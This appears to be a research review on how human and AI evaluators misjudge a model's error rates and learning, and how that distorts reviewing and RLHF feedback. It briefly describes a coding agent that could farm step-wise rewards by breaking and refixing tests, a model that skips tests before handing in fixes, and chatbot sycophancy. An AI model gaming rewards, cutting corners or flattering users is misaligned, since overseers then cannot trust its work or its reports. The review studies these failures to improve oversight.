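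Rarity can also have the opposite effect and make people flag more cases. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people who had no feedback started calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. When unethical research proposals became rarer, people also judged more of the ambiguous proposals unethical. Evaluators looking for something as hard to define as a "misleading tone" might therefore flag more borderline answers as the model improves. Lyu and colleagues note that this effect is weaker and less consistent than the low-prevalence effect.

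### Reviewers of AI output

The most direct test of a false belief about a model's error rate is Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by another model. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Lijo told it that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs had an error.

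In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had an error. Lijo told the reviewer the true rate in one condition and 3% in another.

| | Told 30% (true) | Told 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no lookups | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Briefs that kept a wrong figure | 0% | 22.5% |

The reviewer missed about three-quarters of the errors when it believed the lower rate. It looked up fewer figures, but its standard of proof did not change, because it corrected every error that its lookups exposed. Using the time values in its instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

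A reviewer that checks nothing when the stated error rate is 3% is following its instructions correctly, so the experiment shows how a false rate can affect a review but doesn't show how people would respond to one. It also tested only one model.

AI graders can change their threshold for flagging errors as well as their effort. *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, a study of security reviews by eight models, kept the code the same and changed the text around it. According to the paper's meta-review (2026), the text changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they told vulnerable code from safe code.

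Studies with people have mostly varied how researchers describe an AI adviser. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers described the AI system advising them as 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy, though it was actually right about 93% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high for the "70%" system as for the "95%" one. When the advice was right, the odds were 17% lower for the "70%" system. Overall performance did not differ significantly among the three descriptions, because people who trusted the system less caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice.

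The wording of an error rate can matter even when the rate is the same. In an experiment in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified fictional tissue samples with advice from an AI system. Students told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed less of its wrong advice than students told that it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, a general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who had the system's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

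A good first impression may be as persuasive as a stated accuracy figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. No group saw wrong suggestions among the first ten, so the experiment can't show how much those early suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

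Research on people who review agents' work is only starting. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent whose code was correct, had a defect that the visible tests caught, or had a defect that those tests missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a controlled study of this kind, 36 people missed silent defects but were confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. The design varied the kind of defect but not participants' beliefs about the agent's error rate.

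### Planting errors to measure, and to change, what evaluators catch

A developer can't tell from evaluators' labels alone how many flaws they miss. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely auditing evaluators with their method of inserting known cases. A few planted errors are enough to reveal a large problem without changing what evaluators expect, but the estimate will be rough. With 50 planted errors and a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

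The result also depends on which errors the developer plants. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company when it had at least one lookup, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers and found that all of them struggled with errors of omission, but it notes that nobody knows how well planted errors represent natural ones. Real errors that the same model made in earlier checked work are safer to plant than invented ones, though they leave out any that the earlier checks missed. Planted items should also stay out of the training data.

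Planting many errors can make evaluators more willing to flag outputs. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts when 20% of the practice images showed one. When half of the practice images did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the scored images were no different. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found that the effect carries over to the next block. People labeling skin lesions online became more willing to report melanoma after a block with feedback and 50% melanomas, and less willing after one with feedback and 20%.

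Planting errors in the queue can overcorrect, leading evaluators to flag too many good answers. If a model's true error rate is 2%, about 18% of the queue would have to be planted errors for 20% of it to be flawed. If evaluators then used the flagging threshold that suits a 20% error rate, 78% of their flags on the model's real answers would be false alarms, and the reward model would learn from them.

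Feedback on ordinary work can lead people to miss more flaws. When flaws are rare, people learn from accurate feedback that most of their flags are mistakes. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report an earlier experiment on spotting fake IDs in which feedback increased the low-prevalence effect. Warnings and bursts of frequent fakes had also failed to reduce the effect in this task, and professional ID checkers showed the same effect as other people. In Lyu and colleagues' study, feedback changed people's thresholds without making them better at telling the cells apart. A developer who wants fewer misses should therefore give feedback on a set with plenty of flaws.

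Paying more for each flaw found should lower the threshold. By the formula above, an evaluator who expects a 2% flaw rate will behave like one who expects 20% if a miss costs them 12.25 times as much as a false alarm. But in online search experiments, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that higher rewards for rare targets reduced the effect of prevalence without removing it, and noted that earlier findings conflict. The expense may also grow as models improve. An analysis by Bastani and Cachon, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

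Evaluators can also give the chance that an answer is flawed instead of a yes or no, which lets the developer set the threshold later. If an evaluator's only mistake is to expect 2% of answers to be flawed when 20% are, multiplying their odds by 12.25 corrects it, so a stated 10% becomes 58%. Epping and colleagues estimated a similar correction from images with known answers. Correcting each person's judgments separately raised individuals' miss rate to about 60%. But averaging nine people's corrected judgments and then correcting the average reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

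Adjusting the labels can't recover a flaw the evaluator never looked for. The system counted the reviewer's lookups, so Lijo could tell that the reviewer had stopped checking. A developer can likewise record whether evaluators open the sources, run the code or scroll to the end. If evaluators do these checks and still miss planted errors, a different threshold or better evaluator training may help. If they skip the checks, the developer should require them, make them quicker, or show the evidence beside the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people evidence gathered by an AI fact-checker, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not significantly change it on claims the AI had misjudged.

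## Choosing feedback to teach a learner one has misjudged

The evaluators discussed so far try to report how good an output is. Others choose feedback for the effect they want it to have on the model. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10 and opens with a needless apology. An evaluator who thinks the model apologizes in nearly every answer, and wants it to stop, might give it a 3.

The reward model then learns to deduct four points too many for an apology. To choose a score that teaches well, the evaluator would have to know both what the model being trained does now and how much it will change in response. An evaluator who only reports the quality of a response doesn't need to predict that change.

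### Rewards as messages

A learner can respond to rewards by trying to collect as many as possible, or by reading them as messages about which actions are right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), asked which kind of learner people's feedback suits. They modeled the message-reading learner with Bayes' rule. If $h$ is the record of situations $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, the learner's belief that the teacher wants behavior $\pi^*$ is

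$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Suppose a dog's owner gives it a treat for every step toward the house. A dog that reads the treats as messages learns to walk to the house, but one that maximizes treats learns to walk back and forth along the path and never goes in.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Feedback from 36 of them would have rewarded a dog for going in circles. Each step was scored from −1 to 1, and a six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned an average total of 1.20.

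People kept rewarding steps the dog had already mastered. In a later experiment, a single dog was scripted to improve over several days. Participants judged its ability well (their judgments had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability), and they gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it improved. But they still gave clearly positive rewards after seven perfect days, when feedback equal to the advantage would have fallen to zero.

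Ho and colleagues then had people train six learning algorithms, in three versions of the experiment with 180 participants each. People taught the whole task to the two algorithms that treated feedback as messages. The four reward-maximizing algorithms learned to stay on the path but often didn't learn to enter the house, because they could collect more reward by staying outside. Participants did not reduce the rewards they gave for steps along the way. Simulated teachers that rewarded only reaching the house and punished mistakes succeeded with all six algorithms, which shows that the task was teachable.

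These participants could see what the learner did but misjudged how it learned, so their mistake was not a belief gap. For language models, this mistake matters more when evaluators reward an agent's separate steps than when training treats a whole response as one action, which leaves the model no loop to exploit. If an evaluator gives a coding agent +1 for fixing a failing test and −0.5 for breaking one, the agent gains half a point each time it breaks a test and fixes it.

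People may also pay little attention to the size of a penalty. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. But an algorithm that trains on numerical scores responds to their size.

### People who know their choices will train an AI

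Ho and colleagues asked their participants to teach, but evaluators are usually asked to judge. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied people who knew that an AI would learn from their choices but were not told to teach it. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The participants responded to offers of $1 to $6 and received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

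In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 people heard nothing about training. The first group rejected offers of $3 or less more often, which meant giving up money. In the second experiment, some participants heard that only other people would meet the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as people who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who heard nothing about training.

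Some of the effect may come from feeling watched rather than from a wish to teach. The groups that trained an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder.

People also don't seem to calculate carefully what their feedback will achieve. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have maximized their current and future rewards. They seem to have followed a norm of fairness.

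These experiments make it plausible that evaluators change their feedback when they know it trains a model. They don't show what happens when evaluators are wrong about that model, because the researchers did not vary what participants believed about the AI's behavior. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so each had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

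### Good examples that leave the wrong ideas standing

Teachers can choose sensible examples and still fail if they misjudge what the learner is thinking. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people how a machine with five blocks, A to E, worked. It turned on whenever B and E were both on top, regardless of the other blocks. Each person chose at least three examples to teach the rule to someone who knew nothing about the machine. On average, they chose 8.2 examples and rated their confidence in their teaching at 6.05 out of 7.

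Ten learners saw each teacher's examples, 200 in all, and then predicted whether each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would turn the machine on. Half of the learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6% of the time, which was above chance but below the 74% they would have scored by answering "off" every time.

To find out whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues used a model in which teacher and learner reason about each other. If $D$ is the set of examples and $H$ the true rule, then

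$$p_{\text{teacher}}(D \mid H) \propto p_{\text{learner}}(H \mid D), \qquad p_{\text{learner}}(H \mid D) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(D \mid H)$$

The teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner takes this into account. Aboody and colleagues gave the real teachers' examples to this ideal learner. It worked out the right rule from 15 of the 20 sets when it considered only rules about one or two blocks, but from only 5 when it also considered rules that mix "and" with "or", such as "B and either C or E".

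The human learners considered even stranger rules. When asked how the machine worked, 45 of them gave the wrong kind of explanation, for example that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

In the second experiment, 200 new learners saw the same examples, but first saw two similar machines that certain blocks turned on. The share who described the rule correctly rose from 52% to 75%, and the number of kinds of wrong explanation fell from 45 to 7. The average score on the combinations rose from about 85% to 92%. The examples were therefore good enough for learners who already knew what kind of rule to look for. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers had overlooked the other possibilities, but did not ask the teachers what they thought learners would consider.

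A model can also consider rules that would never occur to a person. Suppose an evaluator teaches it to cite sources by always preferring answers with citations, and those answers are also longer. The comparisons fit the rule "write longer answers" equally well, but the evaluator may never think to rule it out.

### A wrong starting point and a wrong learning rate

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, worked out how much different mistakes about a learner cost. Their learner gives each possible rule $h$ a score, starting at $Q_0(h)$. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies its score by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the examples $S$ contradict the rule $m_h(S)$ times, its score is

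$$Q(h \mid S) = Q_0(h)\,(1-\eta)^{m_h(S)}$$

The learner follows each rule with a probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of correctly labeled examples that brings the learner's expected error down to a target $\epsilon$.

The teacher may be wrong about the learner's starting scores or learning rate, know the correct labels for only some examples, or see the examples differently from the learner. Devidze and colleagues proved that the last two problems do limited harm if small changes to an example rarely change how a rule labels it.

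To compare mistakes about the starting point and the learning rate, suppose a coding model considers two rules, "run the tests before handing in a fix" and "hand it in untested". It starts by handing in untested fixes 90% of the time, so the odds on the wrong rule are 9 to 1. Each example halves these odds ($\eta = 0.5$). The teacher stops once they expect the odds to be at most 1 to 100.

| What the teacher believes | Examples given | Error the teacher expects | Actual error |
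|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| The model starts out wrong 50% of the time | 7 | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| The model starts out wrong 0.5% of the time | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Each example cuts the odds by 80% | 5 | 0.3% | 22% |
| Each example cuts the odds by 20% | 31 | 0.9% | Almost 0% |

A mistake about the learner's starting point affects the calculation once, while a mistake about its learning rate compounds with every example. A teacher who thinks the odds start at 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 leaves them at most nine times too high, however strict the target. If the target is 1 to 10,000, that teacher leaves an error of 0.055%. A teacher who wrongly expects each example to cut the odds by 80% leaves an error of 3.4%, about 340 times the target.

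Devidze and colleagues proved both results in general. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true score, the learner's final error is at most

$$\epsilon \cdot \frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

No such limit exists when the teacher misjudges the learning rate. For any overestimate of the rate, there is a case in which the learner's error stays at 50% or more. Underestimating the rate can make the teacher give far too many examples.

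The limit for the starting point gives little protection when a teacher is badly wrong. The teacher in the third row thinks the model has already learned to run the tests, so they teach it nothing. A teacher who overlooks a rule altogether, as Aboody and colleagues' teachers seem to have done, in effect gives that rule a starting score of zero. Then $\delta_1 = 1$ and the formula sets no limit.

In simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies, Devidze and colleagues found that when a teacher misjudged how fast the learner learns, the harm came mainly from stopping at the wrong time. They suggest using the learner's measured progress, instead of the teacher's forecast, to decide when to stop. A developer can do the same by sampling the model during training, without asking evaluators to guess how fast it learns.

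### What the same mistakes would do to feedback on a model

In Devidze and colleagues' setting, extra examples waste effort but do no harm, because every example is correct. But an evaluator who adjusts scores to change a model's behavior can change it too much. Suppose answers should be 200 words long. The evaluator estimates the current length as $\hat{L}$ and chooses feedback that they expect to change it by $200 - \hat{L}$. If the true length is $L$ and the model responds $c$ times as strongly as the evaluator expects, the new length is $L + c\,(200 - \hat{L})$.

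| Evaluator's mistake | Actual length $L$ | Believed length $\hat{L}$ | $c$ | Length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 1 | 200 |
| Corrects a fault that is gone | 200 | 300 | 1 | 100 |
| Ignores a fault that remains | 300 | 200 | 1 | 300 |
| Thinks the model changes half as fast as it does | 300 | 300 | 2 | 100 |

In real training, an evaluator who saw the model's new answers could change their feedback. But when developers collect feedback in large batches, evaluators may give thousands of ratings before they see a new version of the model.

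It is an inference that evaluators keep correcting a fault the model no longer has, since none of the experiments above gave teachers an outdated picture of the learner. Ho and colleagues' participants kept up well with changes in the behavior of a dog they watched every day. Evaluators who return after an update, or who see only a selection of difficult cases, have less chance to notice that a fault is gone.

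Aboody and colleagues' experiments come closest to showing that teachers fail to correct a fault because they assume the learner doesn't have it, but the learners were people. An evaluator who rates an answer supplied to them may still notice the fault and lower the rating. The risk is greater when evaluators write the prompts or example answers themselves, because they may never choose a task that would reveal the fault.

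There is some evidence that people exaggerate penalties to teach. Participants in a study by Treiman and colleagues rejected offers they would otherwise have been more likely to accept. But the researchers did not measure whether participants thought the AI was slow to learn, so that reason for exaggerating remains an inference.

Exaggerating a penalty can do harm even when the fault is real. Suppose adding a date to an answer is worth +1 if the date is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the model gets 80% of dates right. Adding a date is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 on average. If evaluators score a wrong date at −8 to make sure the model corrects the fault, adding a date seems to be worth 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and the model learns to leave dates out.

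Comparisons limit this problem because evaluators can choose an answer but cannot give that choice extra weight. However, they can still reject the better answer to discourage one fault in it.

### When the instructions say to judge only the output

Many evaluators are told to judge only the output in front of them. If they comply, their beliefs about how the model learns don't affect their ratings. They also have less reason to teach than the participants in these experiments. One person's ratings may be a tiny part of the training data, and an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer will use the ratings can't plan their effect. Checking whether a date is correct also gives less opportunity to teach than deciding whether to accept $3.

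The evidence on whether evaluators would comply with an instruction to judge quality alone is indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people can follow a rule for comparing outputs after being trained on it, which is different from following a line in the instructions. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that they would comply. The researchers invited participants back to play the ultimatum game again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept making the choices they had adopted while training it, apparently out of habit. The researchers had removed the reason to teach but had not asked anyone to judge quality alone, so a clear instruction might work better.

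A developer can test directly whether evaluators are using their ratings to teach the model by having two randomly chosen groups rate the same outputs. The developer tells one group that its ratings will train the model and the other that its ratings will only measure how good the outputs are, and should then use the ratings as promised. If the first group is harsher on particular faults, its members are probably rating to teach. The groups should consist of different people, since someone who gets used to rating this way may keep doing it when the ratings are only for measurement.

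It may also help to give evaluators a separate box for what they think the model should change. They can then ask for fewer apologies there and still give the answer a 7.

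## Measuring what evaluators believe against what the model does

Developers can rarely tell from ratings alone what an evaluator believes about a model. An evaluator can give a harsh score because they expect a lot of the model, want to teach it, or judge the answer strictly. To find a gap between belief and behavior, a developer has to ask evaluators how often they expect a behavior and then count how often it occurs.

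### Counting the behavior

The behavior should be described precisely enough that two people checking the same output would agree on whether it occurred. "Is careless" is too vague, but "submitted a fix without running the tests" can be checked against a coding model's log. Behaviors whose true rate may be near a threshold should get priority. Skipped tests are one such behavior, since in the earlier example the better kind of report depends on whether the rate is above or below 12.5%.

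The developer then draws a representative sample by running the model, with its usual settings, on randomly chosen prompts and keeping every output. Suppose the model skips the tests in 60 of 200 fixes, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. A sample of this size can't show that an evaluator who says 27% is wrong. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs. Rare behaviors also need larger samples, because even if none of the 200 outputs shows the behavior, its true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

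This margin assumes 200 different prompts. If the developer instead ran 20 prompts ten times each, and the model either always or never skipped the tests on a given prompt, the sample would contain only 20 independent observations and the margin would be about 20 points.

Some prompts are worth running several times, because a single try hides inconsistency. Two models might each skip the tests in 30% of fixes, one always on the same 30% of tasks and the other with equal probability on every task. With one try per task, the models look the same. With five, the consistent model skips the tests at least once on 30% of tasks and the inconsistent one on about 83%. An evaluator who believes that the model always tests its database code could be right about the consistent model but not about the other.

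The evaluators whose beliefs the developer wants to measure shouldn't also count the model's errors, since people who expect few errors tend to miss some. If they overlook a fifth of the skipped tests, a true rate of 30% appears as 24%, and evaluators who trust the model too much seem closer to the truth than they are. Using a program to count errors in the logs avoids this problem. For behaviors that need human judgment, people who don't know what rate anyone expects should do the counting.

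### Asking for a number

Evaluators should give their expectations before they see the sample or hear its results. A question about frequency works well, such as "Out of 100 fixes like these, how many will this model hand in without running the tests?" The question should ask about the same behavior and tasks that are counted in the sample.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used a similar question in an experiment with 240 people. Participants stated, from 0 to 100, how likely an AI assistant was to get the next item right. They also said what they would believe if that next answer turned out to be correct, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Call these two answers $b^{+}$ and $b^{-}$. If someone updates by Bayes' rule and their belief is as firm as if they had already seen $n_0$ answers, then

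$$b^{+} - b^{-} = \frac{1}{n_0 + 1}$$

Suppose an evaluator expects 80% of answers to be correct, and would revise that to 82% after seeing a correct answer or 72% after seeing a wrong one. The two revised estimates differ by 10 points, or 0.10, so $n_0$ is 9. If they differed by only 1 point, $n_0$ would be 99, and a few examples would hardly change the evaluator's estimate.

People asked what they expect will often give a number even if they had no expectation beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used in RLHF arise this way. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful prompts were. For 17% of the pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request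 for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These were ratings of text, not beliefs about a model, but an evaluator who has never counted skipped tests could easily make up an answer in the same way. It is therefore best to ask again a few days later with the question reversed, so that evaluators estimate how many of the 100 fixes the model will test. If an evaluator's answers imply skip rates of 10% and 50%, their average matches the true rate of 30%, but the evaluator has no settled belief. Evaluators should also be able to answer "I don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people have this option.

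An evaluator's answers can be consistent but still based on a misunderstanding. For example, the evaluator might count a single quick check as "running the tests" both times. Asking a few evaluators to explain their numbers will reveal such differences.

Asking the question can also affect the ratings, since someone who has just estimated how often a model skips its tests may start looking for skipped tests. The developer can check for this by asking only a random half of the evaluators at first and comparing the two halves' later ratings.

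### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the signed error, which is the believed rate minus the measured rate. For the evaluator who says 2% when the model skips the tests in 30% of fixes, the error is −28 percentage points. The sign matters because too much trust and too much suspicion can push training in opposite directions. However, averaging signed errors can hide large ones, because if one evaluator says 2% and another says 58%, their average error is zero.

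The Brier score captures the size of the error. It treats the evaluator's answer as a forecast for each output, counts 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared differences. If the true rate is $q$ and the evaluator says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Lower Brier scores are better. If the true rate is 30%, an evaluator who says 2% has an expected score of 0.288, and one who says 30% has an expected score of 0.21. The true rate is the single number with the lowest expected score, so a developer who pays evaluators according to their Brier scores gives them a reason to say what they expect.

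Even the evaluator who knows the exact rate scores 0.21, because they can't tell from the rate which fixes went untested. This unavoidable part of the score depends on how common the behavior is, and is only 0.09 for a behavior with a 10% rate. A developer comparing beliefs about different behaviors should therefore subtract it and compare only $(p-q)^2$, the square of the belief gap.

Asking evaluators about each kind of task separately can reveal mistakes that don't show up in an overall figure. Suppose the model skips the tests in 50% of hard fixes and 10% of easy ones, and half of the fixes are hard. An evaluator who believes it skips them in 30% of fixes of either kind would be right about the overall rate but wrong about both kinds.

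| Evaluator's answer for hard fixes | Evaluator's answer for easy fixes | Overall signed error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2% | 2% | −28 points | 0.288 |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.33 |

The evaluator in the last row estimates the overall rate correctly but thinks the model is careless with easy fixes and careful with hard ones. This evaluator scores worse than the one who thinks the model almost never skips its tests.

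A developer can also calculate the correlation between believed and measured rates across many kinds of task, which shows whether evaluators know where the behavior is more common. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used this correlation, along with the signed error and the average absolute error, in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of how well language models predict their own behavior. They also estimated a noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the sampling error in the measured rates. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around 30%, and the developer measures each with only 20 outputs, the ceiling is about 0.7. Without estimating the ceiling, a developer could blame evaluators for a low correlation that is partly due to small samples.

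### What people infer from a few answers

Evaluators form many of their expectations by generalizing from outputs they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to do this the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another.

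The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including math, law and moral reasoning. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one question usually didn't change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs where it would change them, and used more of those pairs. The trained model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs 46% of the time and a correct answer 32% of the time.

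Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models, the strongest being GPT-4, by how well their performance matched people's expectations. The rankings are out of date, but the argument behind them still holds. A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse on the questions people choose to give it. For example, a model might learn multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve the harder-looking problems will reasonably expect it to solve single-variable ones too. In the same way, improving a model at one skill can make evaluators' beliefs about another less accurate.

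Later work has tracked people's beliefs over more than one answer. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants used the same simulated assistant for three tasks in random order, with ten items each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. After each item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's accuracy again. Their beliefs partly carried over between tasks. For each 10-point increase in someone's final estimate for one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

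Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the evaluator who expected 80% accuracy holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on nine earlier answers. They then see ten answers, three of them correct. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 54%. If they adjust half as much, it falls only to 67%, while the true figure is 30%. Most evaluators will probably do worse, because nobody tells them the correct answer after each item.

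Vafa and colleagues found that most answers did not change people's beliefs. Their results probably differ from these because they showed people a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants got to know one assistant. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A developer should therefore ask evaluators about each behavior separately, and expect those who come from another project to bring some of their beliefs with them.

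People often overestimate how accurate AI systems are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. People's confidence matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the models' confidence did, even though people saw the models' explanations. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

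The error can also depend on the task. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants wrongly expected ChatGPT to struggle with the math problems that humans find hard. They lowered their estimate of its chance of success by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in a problem's failure rate among humans. That version of ChatGPT is long outdated, but people may still expect newer models to find the same problems hard that humans do. If so, telling evaluators only that a model is better or worse overall than they think would correct some of their expectations and worsen others.

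### Which behaviors people can predict

People can predict some complicated systems well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. They didn't know the algorithm's rule. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

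The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm's rule was available (it readily came to mind), compact (people could grasp it as a single idea), and aligned (people and the algorithm would apply the idea in the same way). People were right 85% of the time with algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time with the others, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 79.6% of the time with the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions, and 61.6% of the time with the most predictable one that didn't.

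Simpler methods were not always easier to predict. People could predict a neural network that ranked posts by toxicity, but they did poorly with a simple count of words like "I" and "my" because few of them thought of it.

Evaluators are thus more likely to be right about whether a model apologizes after a correction than about whether it skips the tests when a fix is short and the user seems to be in a hurry, because few people would think to connect the length of a fix, the user's hurry, and skipped tests. This extrapolates from ranked posts to language models, and the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition. But it suggests that developers should count behaviors like the second even when evaluators seem confident about them.

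Accurate predictions can also come from a wrong idea. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though the rule they described had little or nothing to do with the real one. Some relied on a feature that usually accompanied the real one, such as retweets when the algorithm ranked by likes. An evaluator may likewise know that a model skips the tests in 30% of fixes but be wrong about when. A change in the tasks or an update to the model could then make the evaluator's predictions wrong, so the measurement is worth repeating after either.

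*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) compared people's predictions of a chatbot's personality traits with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support, then predicted its traits. They misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be, meaning how inclined to flatter users or agree with them.

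Karny and colleagues conclude that people overestimate chatbots' desirable traits and underestimate their undesirable ones, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. Sycophancy was the only undesirable trait that people significantly underestimated. Their predictions for hallucination and discouragement were about right, and they slightly overestimated how antisocial the chatbots would be.

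The scores are also an uncertain measure of behavior, because the researchers did not count how often the chatbots flattered anyone or made something up. They set the top of each scale by the most extreme instructions they had generated for that trait, and participants may have had a different maximum in mind. Participants' predictions rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea of what their instructions would do. It is less clear how far they misjudged the chatbots' actual behavior, and questions about frequency would have made this easier to measure.

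### Does a better view of the AI help?

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want or are about to do. Several experiments have tested a similar ability with AI by giving people more information about a system, or a different impression of it, and measuring whether they get better at predicting its behavior or using it.

Evaluators may base their beliefs about a model on its explanations of its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, and it did not improve at all for some kinds of follow-up question. A study this small could miss a moderate benefit, but confidence clearly rose out of proportion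 to accuracy.

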